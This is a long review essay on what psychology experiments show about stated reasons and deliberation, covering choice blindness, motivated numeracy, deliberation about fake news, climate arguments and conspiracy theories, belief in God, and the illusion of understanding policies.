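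The general result fits the finding that people score somewhat higher on reasoning problems when they have to justify their answers. It also creates a conflict between the third and fourth steps of the inference. If being asked to explain makes a person deliberate, the explanation comes at least partly from this new deliberation and can't be only a report of the thinking behind the first answer. An interviewer may accept this, but should then describe the reply as what the person thinks on reflection, not as the reason they held the opinion.

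In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) used think-aloud to study how people solve ten verbal trick questions, including the one about overtaking the runner in second place. They recruited 99 people on a university campus, and 47 of them thought aloud. Raters listened for two signs of deliberation, reconsidering a first answer and giving a reason for or against any answer. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on scores. In the second study, 102 people recorded themselves online.

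| Final answer | Signs of deliberation | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 80.2% | 68.5% |
| Right | No | 19.8% | 31.5% |
| Lure | No | 71.5% | 75.8% |
| Lure | Yes | 28.5% | 24.2% |

On these questions, people who gave the right answer had usually deliberated aloud, while those who gave the lure usually had not. But in an earlier study by Szaszi and colleagues, which had people think aloud as they solved arithmetic problems, 77 per cent of those who answered correctly began with the right answer.

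The recordings are better evidence than an explanation given later, but they don't always show how someone reached an answer. A person may deliberate silently and say only "second", or may give a reason to justify an answer that came by intuition. Under their criteria, the raters would still count that justification as deliberation. They also agreed only moderately about what they heard.

After each answer, the researchers asked whether the person had thought of the lure at any point. People who solved more of the questions reported thinking of fewer lures, which seems odd if they had mostly used deliberation to correct a tempting mistake. Many of them may have thought of the right answer first and then given a reason for it. Or people who had been tempted may have forgotten this or preferred not to admit it. The recordings, unlike the answers to the later question, can help distinguish these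 possibilities.

People can sometimes accurately describe how they reached even a quick, wrong answer. According to *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, Meyer and Frederick found that people often know how they got 10 cents, apparently by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. Being able to explain an answer is therefore poor evidence of having deliberated over it.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

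In research on choice blindness, experimenters secretly change people's answers and then ask them to explain the new ones. In the first such experiment, in 2005, 120 students chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. *Thinking and Intelligence*, a psychology textbook, reports that students noticed 13 per cent of the switches immediately, mentioned suspicions about another 10 per cent or so afterwards, and in the remaining cases explained a choice they hadn't made.

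In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed some of people's answers to a survey of moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park in Sweden and asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 statements. One version of the survey covered general principles and the other current issues, such as whether the government should monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. A slip of paper carrying some of the statements then stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing statements with the opposite meaning beside the same ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

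The experimenter had people read out some of their answers, including some that had been reversed. After confirming each one by saying "so you do agree that…", the experimenter asked them to explain it. People corrected just under half of the reversed answers, usually saying they must have misread the question. But 69 per cent accepted at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People missed about a third of the reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9, the most extreme ratings.

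The share of switches that people catch varies a great deal.

| Study | What the experimenters switched | Share of switches that people corrected or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2005 | Photographs of faces | 13% immediately, about 10% more later |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral opinions | 47% |
| American voters, first experiment | Political opinions on paper | 12% |
| American voters, second experiment | Political opinions on a computer | 41% |
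| Altered questionnaire | Answers to a set of statements | 61% |
| Colour photographs, 2025 | Choices of the more beautiful picture | 56% at the time |

*Depolarizing American voters* reports the experiments with American voters and suggests that people caught fewer switches on paper because a paper form that rewrites itself is so implausible. Someone who sees an answer in their own handwriting would have to believe either that it was their view or that they had made several large mistakes. On a computer, they could also suspect a malfunction. The questionnaire figure comes from *Self-delivered misinformation*, in which 72 per cent of people still missed at least one of three changes.

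Some people probably notice more than they say. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), researchers asked 41 people to choose between pairs of colour photographs, and on 8 of 30 trials swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. People reported 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked which trials it had affected, people identified 84 per cent, including most of those they hadn't mentioned. Their pupils had also widened, a sign of surprise or arousal, at swapped pictures they didn't report. Ten people had reported no swaps during the experiment, and nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it.

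The researchers conclude that choice blindness is largely a reluctance to speak up. This seems right for the colour photographs, which people could study for five seconds before explaining themselves, but it is less convincing for other material. In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, people later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had let pass. When Hall and colleagues showed people exactly how the moral survey worked and asked whether they had suspected anything, the share of reversals caught rose by only about four percentage points.

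Social pressure plays some part. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025) that people were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed unreliable. But researchers have repeatedly failed to find that people who are more compliant, or keener to make a good impression, catch fewer switches.

For an interviewer, it makes little difference whether people fail to notice a swap or notice it and politely go along. Eight of the ten silent participants said that they had gone along with the swapped pictures and given reasons for choosing them, so their reasons were invented even though they knew what they had chosen. A wrong summary in an interview could also lead people to invent reasons. The HugAgent chatbot relies on what people say about themselves, so if it misread an answer and the person then defended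 the misreading, its map of their beliefs would be wrong.

Defending an altered answer may also change a person's opinion. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier evidence that people come to like an option more after an experimenter has passed it off as their choice. Such changes don't always extend to behaviour or intentions. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports no change in how people in Argentina planned to vote, although earlier work in Sweden had found one. Participants were also less confident in the altered answers even when they hadn't detected the change, so they apparently retained some trace of their original opinion.

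### When looking for reasons changes the answer

Asking people to explain a judgment can change it. In a 1991 experiment by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. The ratings of a control group agreed fairly well with those of expert tasters, with a correlation of 0.55. Among students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them, the correlation was only 0.11.

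Wilson's explanation is that some reasons are much easier to put into words than others. A person can easily say that a jam is lumpy, and may then decide they dislike it, even though lumpiness hardly affected how much they enjoyed it. In a later study, people who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it several weeks later than people who chose without doing so. The effect is weaker for topics people know well, perhaps because the reasons they think of are closer to what matters to them.

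Taste in jam is a poor model for views on surveillance, because the reasons that are easiest to state about surveillance may also be the most relevant. Even so, a man who dislikes cameras mainly because they make him uneasy might talk about their cost when asked why, because that is easier to explain. He might then soften his opposition on learning that they are cheap.

In an unpublished study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told students about a brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Many students said it was wrong because of the risk of deformed children or emotional damage, and the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Some students then dropped reason after reason but kept their judgement, and admitted they couldn't explain it. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that people reach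 moral judgements by intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

Later researchers have questioned this interpretation. In 2015 Royzman, Kim and Leeman reported that many people don't believe that nobody in the story would suffer. If so, their first reason may have been their real one, and they gave it up only because the interviewer wouldn't accept it. People may also think the pair took an unacceptable risk, as a drunk driver does even if he gets home safely. Dumbfounding has appeared in later replications, but how often it appears depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

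Choice blindness also complicates Haidt's account. Hall and colleagues note that their results fit the idea that people invent moral reasons after the fact. But if strong gut feelings had produced the original opinions, the reversed statements should have felt wrong, and many people did not notice the reversal.

An interviewer who rebuts every reason learns less than it might seem, because a person who runs out of arguments may never have had any, or may have a good one that they can't defend against a practised opponent.

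### What the question tells people

People also learn something from being asked a question. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020), in *Children change their answers in response to neutral follow-up questions*, ran three experiments in which a questioner repeated a question to four- and five-year-olds without commenting on their first answer. The children changed their answers more often when the questioner seemed to know the right answer than when the questioner seemed not to.

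This can be a sensible response. Suppose a girl thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that her answer is right. She expects a teacher who knows the answer to repeat the question 20 per cent of the time after a right answer and 60 per cent of the time after a wrong one. If the teacher does repeat it, the chance that she was right is

(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.14 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 0.44

She now has good reason to change her answer, though she has learned nothing new about the subject and may not have thought about it further. If the questioner doesn't know the answer and is equally likely to repeat the question either way, the chance stays at 70 per cent.

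Adults are less easily led than children, and an interviewer can't know a respondent's opinion better than she does. But she may assume the interviewer knows more about crime figures, and take "Are you sure the cameras reduce burglary?" as a hint that they don't.

People also have a motive to sound as if they are deliberating. *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* (Dolan, 2025) reports on 13 studies by Wim De Neys and Matthieu Raoelison. In the first seven, people read short descriptions of someone who solved complex problems either intuitively or by careful thought, and rated that person's intelligence and trustworthiness. They preferred the careful thinker even when both were equally accurate, for example 95 per cent of the time. When they could bet money on one of the two, they were far more likely to choose the careful thinker. The preference persisted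 when raters had only a few seconds to answer or had to remember a complicated pattern, so the preference itself seems to be intuitive.

These studies measured how people judge others, using written descriptions of objective problems. They didn't test whether interviewees pretend to deliberate. People may also prefer intuition in more personal matters. Still, someone who wants to seem intelligent has a reason to pause, mention both sides and describe a snap judgement as a considered one.

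### Answers written by a language model

In online studies, the reasons may not come from the participant at all. Zhang, Xu and Alvero reported in 2025 that about a third of the participants they surveyed on the recruitment platform Prolific had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. This figure is self-reported, so the true share could be higher. It also covers everything from tidying a sentence to pasting in a whole reply, so the answers differ greatly in how much of the participant's own thinking they contain.

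Answers pasted from a language model are a particular problem for research on deliberation because they tend to look deliberate. In Deng and colleagues' study, language models' explanations scored as more analytical and less intuitive than people's. A researcher who used a similar scale to test whether follow-up questions work could find an improvement only because longer questions led more people to paste in an answer. Standard attention checks do little to catch these answers because a language model can pass them easily.

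Recording speech makes it harder for participants to paste in answers, and Byrd and colleagues' second study shows that recording is practical online. Participants can still read a generated answer aloud, but they probably won't say anything like "1st. No … 2nd. Whoopsie", as one of Byrd and colleagues' participants did. Researchers can also record whether people paste text into the answer box, and ask about AI use at the end while promising that an honest answer won't affect payment.

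### Checks on stated reasons

The most direct check is to change the stated reason and see whether the opinion changes too. If people say they support cameras because of burglary, a researcher can randomly tell half of them that cameras have cut burglary in similar towns and the other half that they haven't. If people believe what they were told and support is still the same in both groups, burglary probably matters less to them than they said. This tests reasons across a group, so it can't show why any one person holds an opinion.

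Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders is relatively easy to run. Researchers can describe a participant and the question to strangers and ask them to guess the participant's reasons. If the guesses match the participant's account, the account may still be true, but it isn't evidence that the participant has special insight into their own reasoning.

Other people can also help show whether a stated reason is complete. In an experiment Ericsson and Simon describe, people learned to sort examples into categories and wrote down their rule. Others then sorted the same examples using only the written rule, and mostly agreed with the original choices. An interviewer could similarly give a woman's reasons for her view on cameras to someone else, who would predict her view of several new cases, such as cameras in a school or on a bus. The interviewer would then ask her about those cases.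 Poor predictions would suggest that she had left out something important.

The wording and timing of questions also matter. Ericsson and Simon give the example of asking people whether they used subgoals, or intermediate steps, to solve a problem. Anyone can say yes, but someone who immediately names a relevant subgoal has given much better evidence. In an interview, "What went through your mind just now?" is more likely to draw on memory than "Why do you think that?", especially if asked straight after the answer. *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* recommends combining what people say with a record of where they look, since each can supply information the other lacks. This works for reading on a screen but would be less useful in a spoken interview.

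Measuring how people think can also change how they think. Double and Birney found that rating their confidence after each problem helped people who were already sure of their reasoning ability and harmed those who weren't. The word "confident" seemed partly responsible, because asking instead how "likely" an answer was to be right reduced the effect. Researchers who ask how sure people are should therefore leave the question out for a randomly chosen group.

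Finally, interviewers can ask everyone the same follow-up question, whatever they answer, and tell them so beforehand, so that nobody has reason to take it as a sign of a wrong answer. When interviewers summarise someone's opinion, they can invite corrections and mention that they sometimes get things wrong, since people seem more willing to object to someone they think can make mistakes.

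## What deliberation does to beliefs

The last step of the inference is that if someone's stated belief changes after a follow-up question, deliberation changed it. To test this, psychologists vary how much people can deliberate and compare the beliefs those people report. They have done so with beliefs about news stories, climate change, conspiracy theories and God, but haven't always measured a change of belief in the ordinary sense.

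Suppose a woman rates her support for street cameras at 7 out of 10, answers some questions, and then rates it at 5. She may have changed her mind, or she may have picked a slightly different number because people rarely give exactly the same rating twice. If she instead says her support would drop to 5 if the police kept the footage for ten years, she has judged a hypothetical case, and her opinion of the actual proposal may not have changed. The "belief updates" that Li and colleagues collected for HugAgent were judgements about hypothetical cases like this. A lasting change is one she would still report a month later, without having just been questioned about it.

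The experiments in this section mostly compare ratings. In some, each person rates the same thing twice. In others, one group answers quickly and another takes its time, and the researchers infer the effect of deliberation from the difference between the groups, although no individual has changed an answer. None of the researchers followed up later to see whether changes lasted.

### Three predictions

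One prediction is that deliberation makes people's beliefs more accurate, whatever their politics, because people who think for longer notice more mistakes.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, predicts that deliberation makes people's beliefs more partisan. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but friends and colleagues can stop trusting a person whose opinion they consider wrong. People therefore have a good reason to defend their group's position, and those who reason well can defend it better. Psychologists call this motivated System 2 reasoning. Kahan expects it only on the few subjects where opinions have become signs of group membership, and not on subjects such as whether antibiotics work, which don't divide Americans by party.

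A third possibility is that people who deliberate compare a new claim more carefully with what they already believe about the subject. Their judgements then become more coherent, which makes them more accurate if the earlier beliefs were right and less accurate if they were wrong.

People's politics and their factual beliefs tend to go together, so coherence with existing beliefs is easily mistaken for partisanship. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook separated politics from factual beliefs by asking people about both. The table shows what the coherence and partisanship theories each predict when people have time to think about an argument that global warming is natural.

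| Person | If deliberation brings accuracy | If it brings partisanship | If it brings coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat who accepts human-caused climate change | Agrees less | Agrees less | Agrees less |
| Democrat who denies it | Agrees less | Agrees less | Agrees more |
| Republican who accepts it | Agrees less | Agrees more | Agrees less |
| Republican who denies it | Agrees less | Agrees more | Agrees more |

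All three theories make the same prediction about Democrats who accept climate change, so data from these Democrats can't help decide between the theories. Republicans who accept it are much more useful, and they were a majority of the Republicans in both of Bago and colleagues' samples.

### Motivated numeracy

The best-known evidence for the partisan prediction comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what the results meant. For some, the study was about banning concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* explains the numbers.

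| | Cities where crime rose | Cities where crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| With a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban, or 75 per cent, and in 107 of the 128 without one, or 84 per cent, so cities with a ban did better. At a glance, the ban seems to have raised crime, because 223 is by far the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the right answer was that cities with a ban did worse. Others saw the numbers presented as results for a skin cream.

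The problem was hard, and 59 per cent of people got it wrong. People who scored well on a separate numeracy test did better on the skin cream version whatever their politics. On the handgun version, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited the person's politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated that people who solved seven of the nine numeracy questions were 45 percentage points more likely to get the handgun version right when the data supported their side than when the data went against it. Among people who solved three, the gap was 25 points.

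Kahan and colleagues explain this by supposing that people calculate only when they dislike what they see at first. To a numerate conservative glancing at the table above, the ban seems to have raised crime, and he stops there. With the headings swapped, the ban seems at first glance to have reduced crime, so he does the division and finds that it didn't.

The evidence for this explanation was never very strong. The gap was 20 points larger among the more numerate than among the less numerate, with a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as 4 points. The study also didn't control how much anyone deliberated. It compared people who were good with numbers with people who weren't, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they knew about gun laws.

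Other researchers have mostly failed to find the effect. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman found that people's politics biased their answers, but they did not find that numeracy made the bias worse. Kahan objected that their sample was smaller and less varied than his. He also told them, in an email printed in the blog post *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), that it was misleading to speak of a failed replication when the designs differed.

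Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to address that objection. They count one earlier team, in Australia, that reproduced the effect, six that failed to reproduce it, and three that got mixed results. Their own sample of 2,355 people was twice the size of Kahan's and represented the American population. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that it would be representative enough. They used the same numbers for gun control and for four other divisive subjects, including immigration and taxes.

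People were 9 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics. More numerate people did better, and numeracy helped them just as much when the answer was unwelcome. On gun control, the subject Kahan had used, the pattern was even reversed, with a bias of 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half, though the difference between the halves could be due to chance.

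Stagnaro and colleagues found a partisan bias but no evidence that skilled reasoners are more prone to it. A bias of 8 points remained after they accounted for people's prior beliefs about the policy. This counts against the view that apparent partisanship always just reflects consistency with earlier factual beliefs.

Numeracy is only an indirect measure of deliberation. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, varied deliberation directly. They asked about 1,200 people in Sweden to interpret tables of data, and randomly gave some of them 45 seconds per table and the rest unlimited time. One table showed that crime had fallen in communities that took in refugees. People who saw themselves as "Swedes" were 14 percentage points less likely to read it correctly than those who saw themselves as "world citizens". Another showed that companies with gender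 quotas had done worse, and people who valued equality over free choice in hiring were 13 percentage points less likely to read it correctly.

The time limit made people less accurate on both political tables but had no detectable effect on the bias. This fits poorly with Kahan's view, which would predict less bias when people have less time to rationalise, and with the hope that time to think will remove bias. The results for numeracy were no clearer, since more numerate people showed less bias about refugees but more about quotas. The 45-second limit may still have allowed a good deal of thought, as people without a limit typically took 56 seconds.

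More recent experiments suggest that the difficulty of the problem matters more. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, used similar tables. The political version was about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism. People answered once, then saw the same table again with some help. In one experiment, with 974 participants in Britain, an explanation of how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly. In another, adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially.

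The bias shrank most when people were given the percentages, which left them with the least to deliberate about. People who had the method explained to them still had to do the calculation themselves. Gustafsson and colleagues suspect that people fall back on their beliefs when a calculation seems more trouble than it is worth. If they are right, an interviewer who wants people to read crime figures fairly would do better to present the figures clearly than to ask people to think harder about a confusing table.

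### News headlines

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) tested the three predictions more directly in *Fake news, fast and slow*. They asked 1,012 Americans whether each of 16 headlines from social media accurately described something that had happened. Half the headlines were true and half were false, and each half included some that suited Democrats and some that suited Republicans. Most participants followed the two-response design, giving their first answer within seven seconds while remembering a dot pattern. The others answered once, with no time limit.

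People became better at telling true headlines from false ones when they could think again, mainly because they believed fewer of the false ones. Between first and final answers, the ratio of the odds of accepting a true headline to the odds of accepting a false one rose by about 43 per cent, where the odds are the chance of accepting a headline divided by the chance of rejecting it.

People were more likely to believe headlines that suited their side, but this bias hardly changed between their first and final answers, and it did not grow. The answers of people who took their own time are even stronger evidence against Kahan's prediction. These people were more likely than those in a hurry to believe true headlines that went against their politics. A motivated reasoner should use the extra time to dismiss such headlines.

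These unhurried people also gave better answers than the final answers of people who had first answered in a hurry, at least on headlines that went against their politics. The same happened in a preliminary experiment with 623 people and politically neutral headlines. Answering in a hurry first apparently made people's final answers worse, even when they had unlimited time to reconsider. An interviewer who asks for a gut reaction first, to contrast it with a considered view, may therefore get a worse considered view.

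The results favour accuracy over partisanship but don't distinguish accuracy from coherence. Most people know enough about the world to find a fabricated headline implausible, so checking it against what they know will usually lead them to the truth. Bago and colleagues admit that belief in the false headlines was low from the start, so their sample may have contained few of the most easily fooled people. To distinguish accuracy from coherence, a study would need a subject on which many people's earlier beliefs are wrong.

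### Arguments about climate change

Bago and colleagues ran two experiments on climate change, with 1,007 and 1,266 Americans. Each person read three arguments that humans are changing the climate or that the consequences will be serious, and three arguments to the contrary. They rated their agreement with each from 0 to 100. None of the arguments mentioned parties or politicians. Some people had to answer within 28 seconds while remembering a dot pattern, while others had no time limit and nothing to memorize.

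On average, unhurried people gave ratings closer to the scientific consensus. This happened because most participants already accepted the consensus, not because deliberation made them more accurate. The table shows how much more or less people agreed with the contrary arguments when they had time to think.

| Group | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who accepted human-caused climate change | −8.1 | −8.5 |
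| Everyone who denied it | +13.2 | +10.1 |
| Republicans who accepted it | −6.2 | −5.9 |
| Republicans who denied it | +14.3 | +13.8 |

Deliberation moved Republicans in opposite directions depending on their earlier beliefs, which fits only the coherence prediction. Once Bago and colleagues accounted for those beliefs, party made no detectable difference to the effect of deliberation.

Time to think made no reliable difference to people's opinions of the arguments *for* human-caused climate change, which none of the three theories had predicted. Bago and colleagues suggest that people had heard those arguments before and already knew what they thought of them. To test this, they asked another 4,733 people how familiar each argument was. The arguments for climate change averaged 53 out of 100, compared with 42 for the arguments against. The less familiar an argument was, the more deliberation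 brought people's ratings of it into line with their beliefs (a correlation of −0.64 across arguments).

No experiment can randomly assign people to deny climate change, and Bago and colleagues concede that denial may be part of Republican identity only for the Republicans who deny it. If so, the deniers might have been protecting that identity. The researchers prefer to explain the results by coherence with earlier beliefs, because this explanation is simpler and because people also rely on earlier beliefs when no group loyalty is at stake.

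The other doubt is that part of the apparent effect of deliberation may come from having time to finish reading the argument. The 28-second limit was the average time that people in a separate test took just to read an argument, and one of the arguments is about 170 words long, so many people in a hurry can't have finished. Hurried people who accepted climate change also agreed with the contrary arguments more than hurried deniers did, which is hard to explain if they had taken in the arguments.

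### Why a growing gap need not be bias

Deliberation can make two groups disagree more about a piece of evidence even when both are reasoning fairly, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a woman is 90 per cent sure that street cameras reduce burglary, and a man thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they do. Both read a report in which an organisation they know nothing about claims that cameras do not reduce burglary. They agree that the organisation is equally likely to be reliable (right 90 per cent of the time) or random (right 50 per cent of the time).

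A reliable source would deny this either by being wrong about a true claim or by being right about a false one. From the woman's point of view, the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. From the man's, it is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Both think a random source would deny it with a chance of 0.5. Since they began by considering the two kinds of source equally likely, the chance that this one is reliable is now

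woman: 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.50) ≈ 0.26

man: 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.50) ≈ 0.62

The two readers had the same opinion of the source before they read the report and now have very different ones. Neither has made a mistake. Each has reasoned that a source is probably not good if it contradicts what they have good grounds to believe.

Their disagreement about cameras can then lead them to disagree about other subjects. If both think a new bus lane is as likely as not to shorten journeys, and the organisation then says it will, the woman should now put the chance at about 61 per cent and the man at about 75.

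Reasoning correctly in this way doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. Bago and colleagues give the example of a four-year-old whose parents and grandparents say that Santa Claus is real. It is reasonable for the child to believe them over another child who says otherwise.

The calculation also doesn't show that real people are being fair, since a biased person could also distrust unwelcome sources. One check is how belief in the original claim changes. In this example, the woman's confidence that cameras work should fall from 90 per cent to about 79, because even a source she distrusts is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. If reading the denial made her *more* confident, she would be reasoning badly. Bago and colleagues asked people what they believed about climate change only once, either before or after the arguments, so their results can't be checked this way.

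### Conspiracy theories

Some earlier research suggested that analytical thinking reduces belief in conspiracy theories. Bago, Rand and Pennycook, in *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?*, were unconvinced, partly because people may infer from an instruction to think rationally what the researcher hopes to hear. The earlier experiments also included no true explanations for comparison, so they couldn't show whether deliberation made people better at recognising conspiracy theories or just more doubtful about everything.

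The first of their own two experiments had 1,028 participants and used famous events, such as the moon landings and the death of Princess Diana. For each event, each participant read the official explanation, a conspiracy theory, or a list of supposed flaws in the official explanation, such as the lack of stars in photographs from the moon. Time to think made no detectable difference to how well people distinguished official explanations from conspiracy theories.

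The second experiment, with 1,000 participants, used less familiar theories, including one that environmental terrorists blew up the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. Everyone read the background at their own pace, but the hurried group then had only 15 seconds to read the explanation and rate its accuracy. This time deliberation helped, widening the gap between ratings of official explanations and conspiracy theories by 0.16 standard deviations. It still didn't help people see through the lists of supposed flaws, perhaps because these raise doubts without making a definite claim that people could check against what they know.

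Before the experiment, participants rated two general statements, including one that small groups secretly manipulate world events. The researchers divided the participants into quarters by their ratings.

| Belief in conspiracies in general | How much deliberation widened the gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.50 |
| Second quarter | 0.10 |
| Third quarter | −0.01 |
| Highest quarter | 0.38 |

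No simple theory yet fits this pattern. The coherence theory explains the improvement in the lowest quarter, but it predicts that people in the highest quarter should have found conspiracy theories *more* convincing after thinking about them, and they improved instead. If deliberation just made people more accurate, the middle quarters should have improved too. Bago and colleagues looked at the quarters only after seeing the data, and the estimates for the extreme groups are imprecise, so the pattern may not replicate.

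It is also unclear why the second experiment found an improvement and the first did not. The second used less familiar theories and a tighter deadline, and either change could be the reason. Neither experiment gave participants new evidence against a theory, as someone arguing with a believer would, so the improvement must have come from what participants already knew.

### Belief in God

Research on religion shows that relying on prompts to study deliberation can be badly misleading. It began with the finding that people who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test and similar measures are, on average, somewhat less religious. In 2012 Will Gervais and Ara Norenzayan reported four experiments in which prompting people to think analytically weakened their belief in God. The results seemed to show that religious belief depends on intuition and that deliberation undermines it.

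In 2017 Sanchez and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with a much larger sample and found no significant effect. Yilmaz and Isler (2019) point out in *Reflection increases belief in God through self-questioning among non-believers* that the original prompts included the pictures of *The Thinker*, scrambled sentences and hard-to-read fonts that later studies found ineffective.

The failed replication is a good reason to stop believing the 2012 result. But its participants probably deliberated no more than usual, so it is not evidence that deliberation leaves belief in God unchanged.

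Yilmaz and Isler instead used time limits in two experiments with 1,602 people in total, and paid a bonus to those who kept to the limits. They expected to confirm that reflection weakens belief. In the first experiment, 999 people rated the existence of God from 0 ("definitely does not exist") to 100 ("definitely exists"). One group had to answer within 5 seconds, another had to reflect for 20 seconds, and a control group had no limit.

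| | Within 5 seconds | No limit | After 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 61.0 | 60.6 | 61.4 |
| Believers | 82.6 | 80.6 | 83.0 |
| Atheists and agnostics | 8.7 | 13.1 | 15.1 |

The comparison Yilmaz and Isler had planned, among all participants, showed no effect. Among atheists and agnostics alone, those who had waited gave higher ratings than those in a hurry. They treated this result as tentative and designed the second experiment to test it.

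In that experiment, 603 people answered on a scale from 1 to 5, first within 5 seconds and then again after being told to reflect for 20 seconds. The average rose from 3.55 to 3.61, a statistically significant but tiny change, and non-believers again moved more than believers. Seventy-eight per cent gave the same answer both times. Of the rest, 82 people moved towards belief and 50 moved away from it.

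Yilmaz and Isler suggest that reflection made people less certain of their first answer but didn't persuade anyone that God exists. Almost everyone who revised an answer on the disbelieving side moved towards "not sure". The scale explains some of this, because people who first answered "definitely does not exist" could only move in that direction. But people who first said "probably does not exist" could have moved either way, and 25 of them moved up the scale, towards belief, while only one moved down. Among those who first said "probably exists", the changes were nearly balanced, with 20 down and 17 up. So the increase in doubt seems real, and it was mostly among non-believers.

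It is less certain that reflection caused this. In the first experiment, non-believers who had to wait before answering scored 6.4 points higher than those who were rushed. Non-believers in the control group, who answered at their own pace, scored 4.5 points higher than the rushed group and only 1.9 points lower than the group that waited. Most of the difference therefore arose because rushed non-believers gave lower ratings than usual. The second experiment had no such control group. When Isler and Yilmaz later tested a 20-second delay on reasoning problems, it had no effect on how well people did. The religious experiments seem to show that non-believers sound surer of themselves when rushed, so the results may reflect hurry as much as deliberation.

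That leaves the correlation unexplained. In the second experiment, people who scored higher on a reasoning test believed in God slightly less, both before and after reflecting, but they were no more likely to change their answer in either direction. Yilmaz and Isler think a habit of reflection could affect which beliefs a person settles into over many years, while a prompt in an experiment produces at most a brief moment of doubt. If so, a ten-minute experiment would miss any lasting change, and the correlation alone can't show that reflection caused it.

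### Settled opinions and new questions

Yilmaz and Isler did not expect a large effect, because most adults have answered the question of God's existence many times and regard their answer as part of who they are. They cite an earlier study by Yilmaz and Saribay in which prompting people to reflect didn't change whether they called themselves liberal or conservative, but did change the opinions they formed about a newspaper article.

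The same difference may explain why deliberation had no detectable effect on ratings of familiar arguments about climate change or of famous conspiracy theories, but some effect on ratings of unfamiliar ones. This pattern appears across a few studies, but no one has tested it by making the same argument familiar to some people and new to others.

If this holds, asking people to think more is least likely to change opinions that matter to them, such as whether the town should have cameras at all. Yet interviewers usually want to know whether people will reconsider those opinions. People's answers about an unfamiliar case, such as cameras that can recognise faces, are more likely to depend on how long they think. But someone who opposes those cameras after thinking about them has formed a new opinion and may not have changed an old one.

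## Telling deliberation apart from persuasion

Most experiments on deliberation and belief give everyone the same information and vary how long people can think about it. Conversations usually change both the information and the thinking time. If a man stops supporting street cameras after ten minutes of questions, it may be because the questions made him think or because he learned something new from them.

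### Explaining how a policy works

*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) tested questions that supply almost no information. Earlier research had found that people think they know how toilets and combination locks work until they try to explain them. Fernbach and colleagues suspected that the same overconfidence supports extreme opinions about policy.

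In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, such as a national flat tax, and then explained how two of them worked. Their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. The researchers also measured how extreme people's opinions were, using the distance from the middle of another seven-point scale:

extremity = |rating − 4|

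Extremity is the distance between a person's rating and the scale's midpoint of 4, so someone strongly against a policy (1) and someone strongly in favour (7) both score 3. Among the 87 people who rated their position before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28.

This could be a demand effect, since people who have just explained a policy badly may feel they ought to sound less sure. The other 111 participants therefore gave their position only after explaining. The extremity of their positions averaged 1.19, also lower than the 1.41 that the first group had reported beforehand. So the moderation didn't depend on people adjusting an earlier rating. But the second group had also just struggled to explain a policy, so embarrassment could have affected their ratings too.

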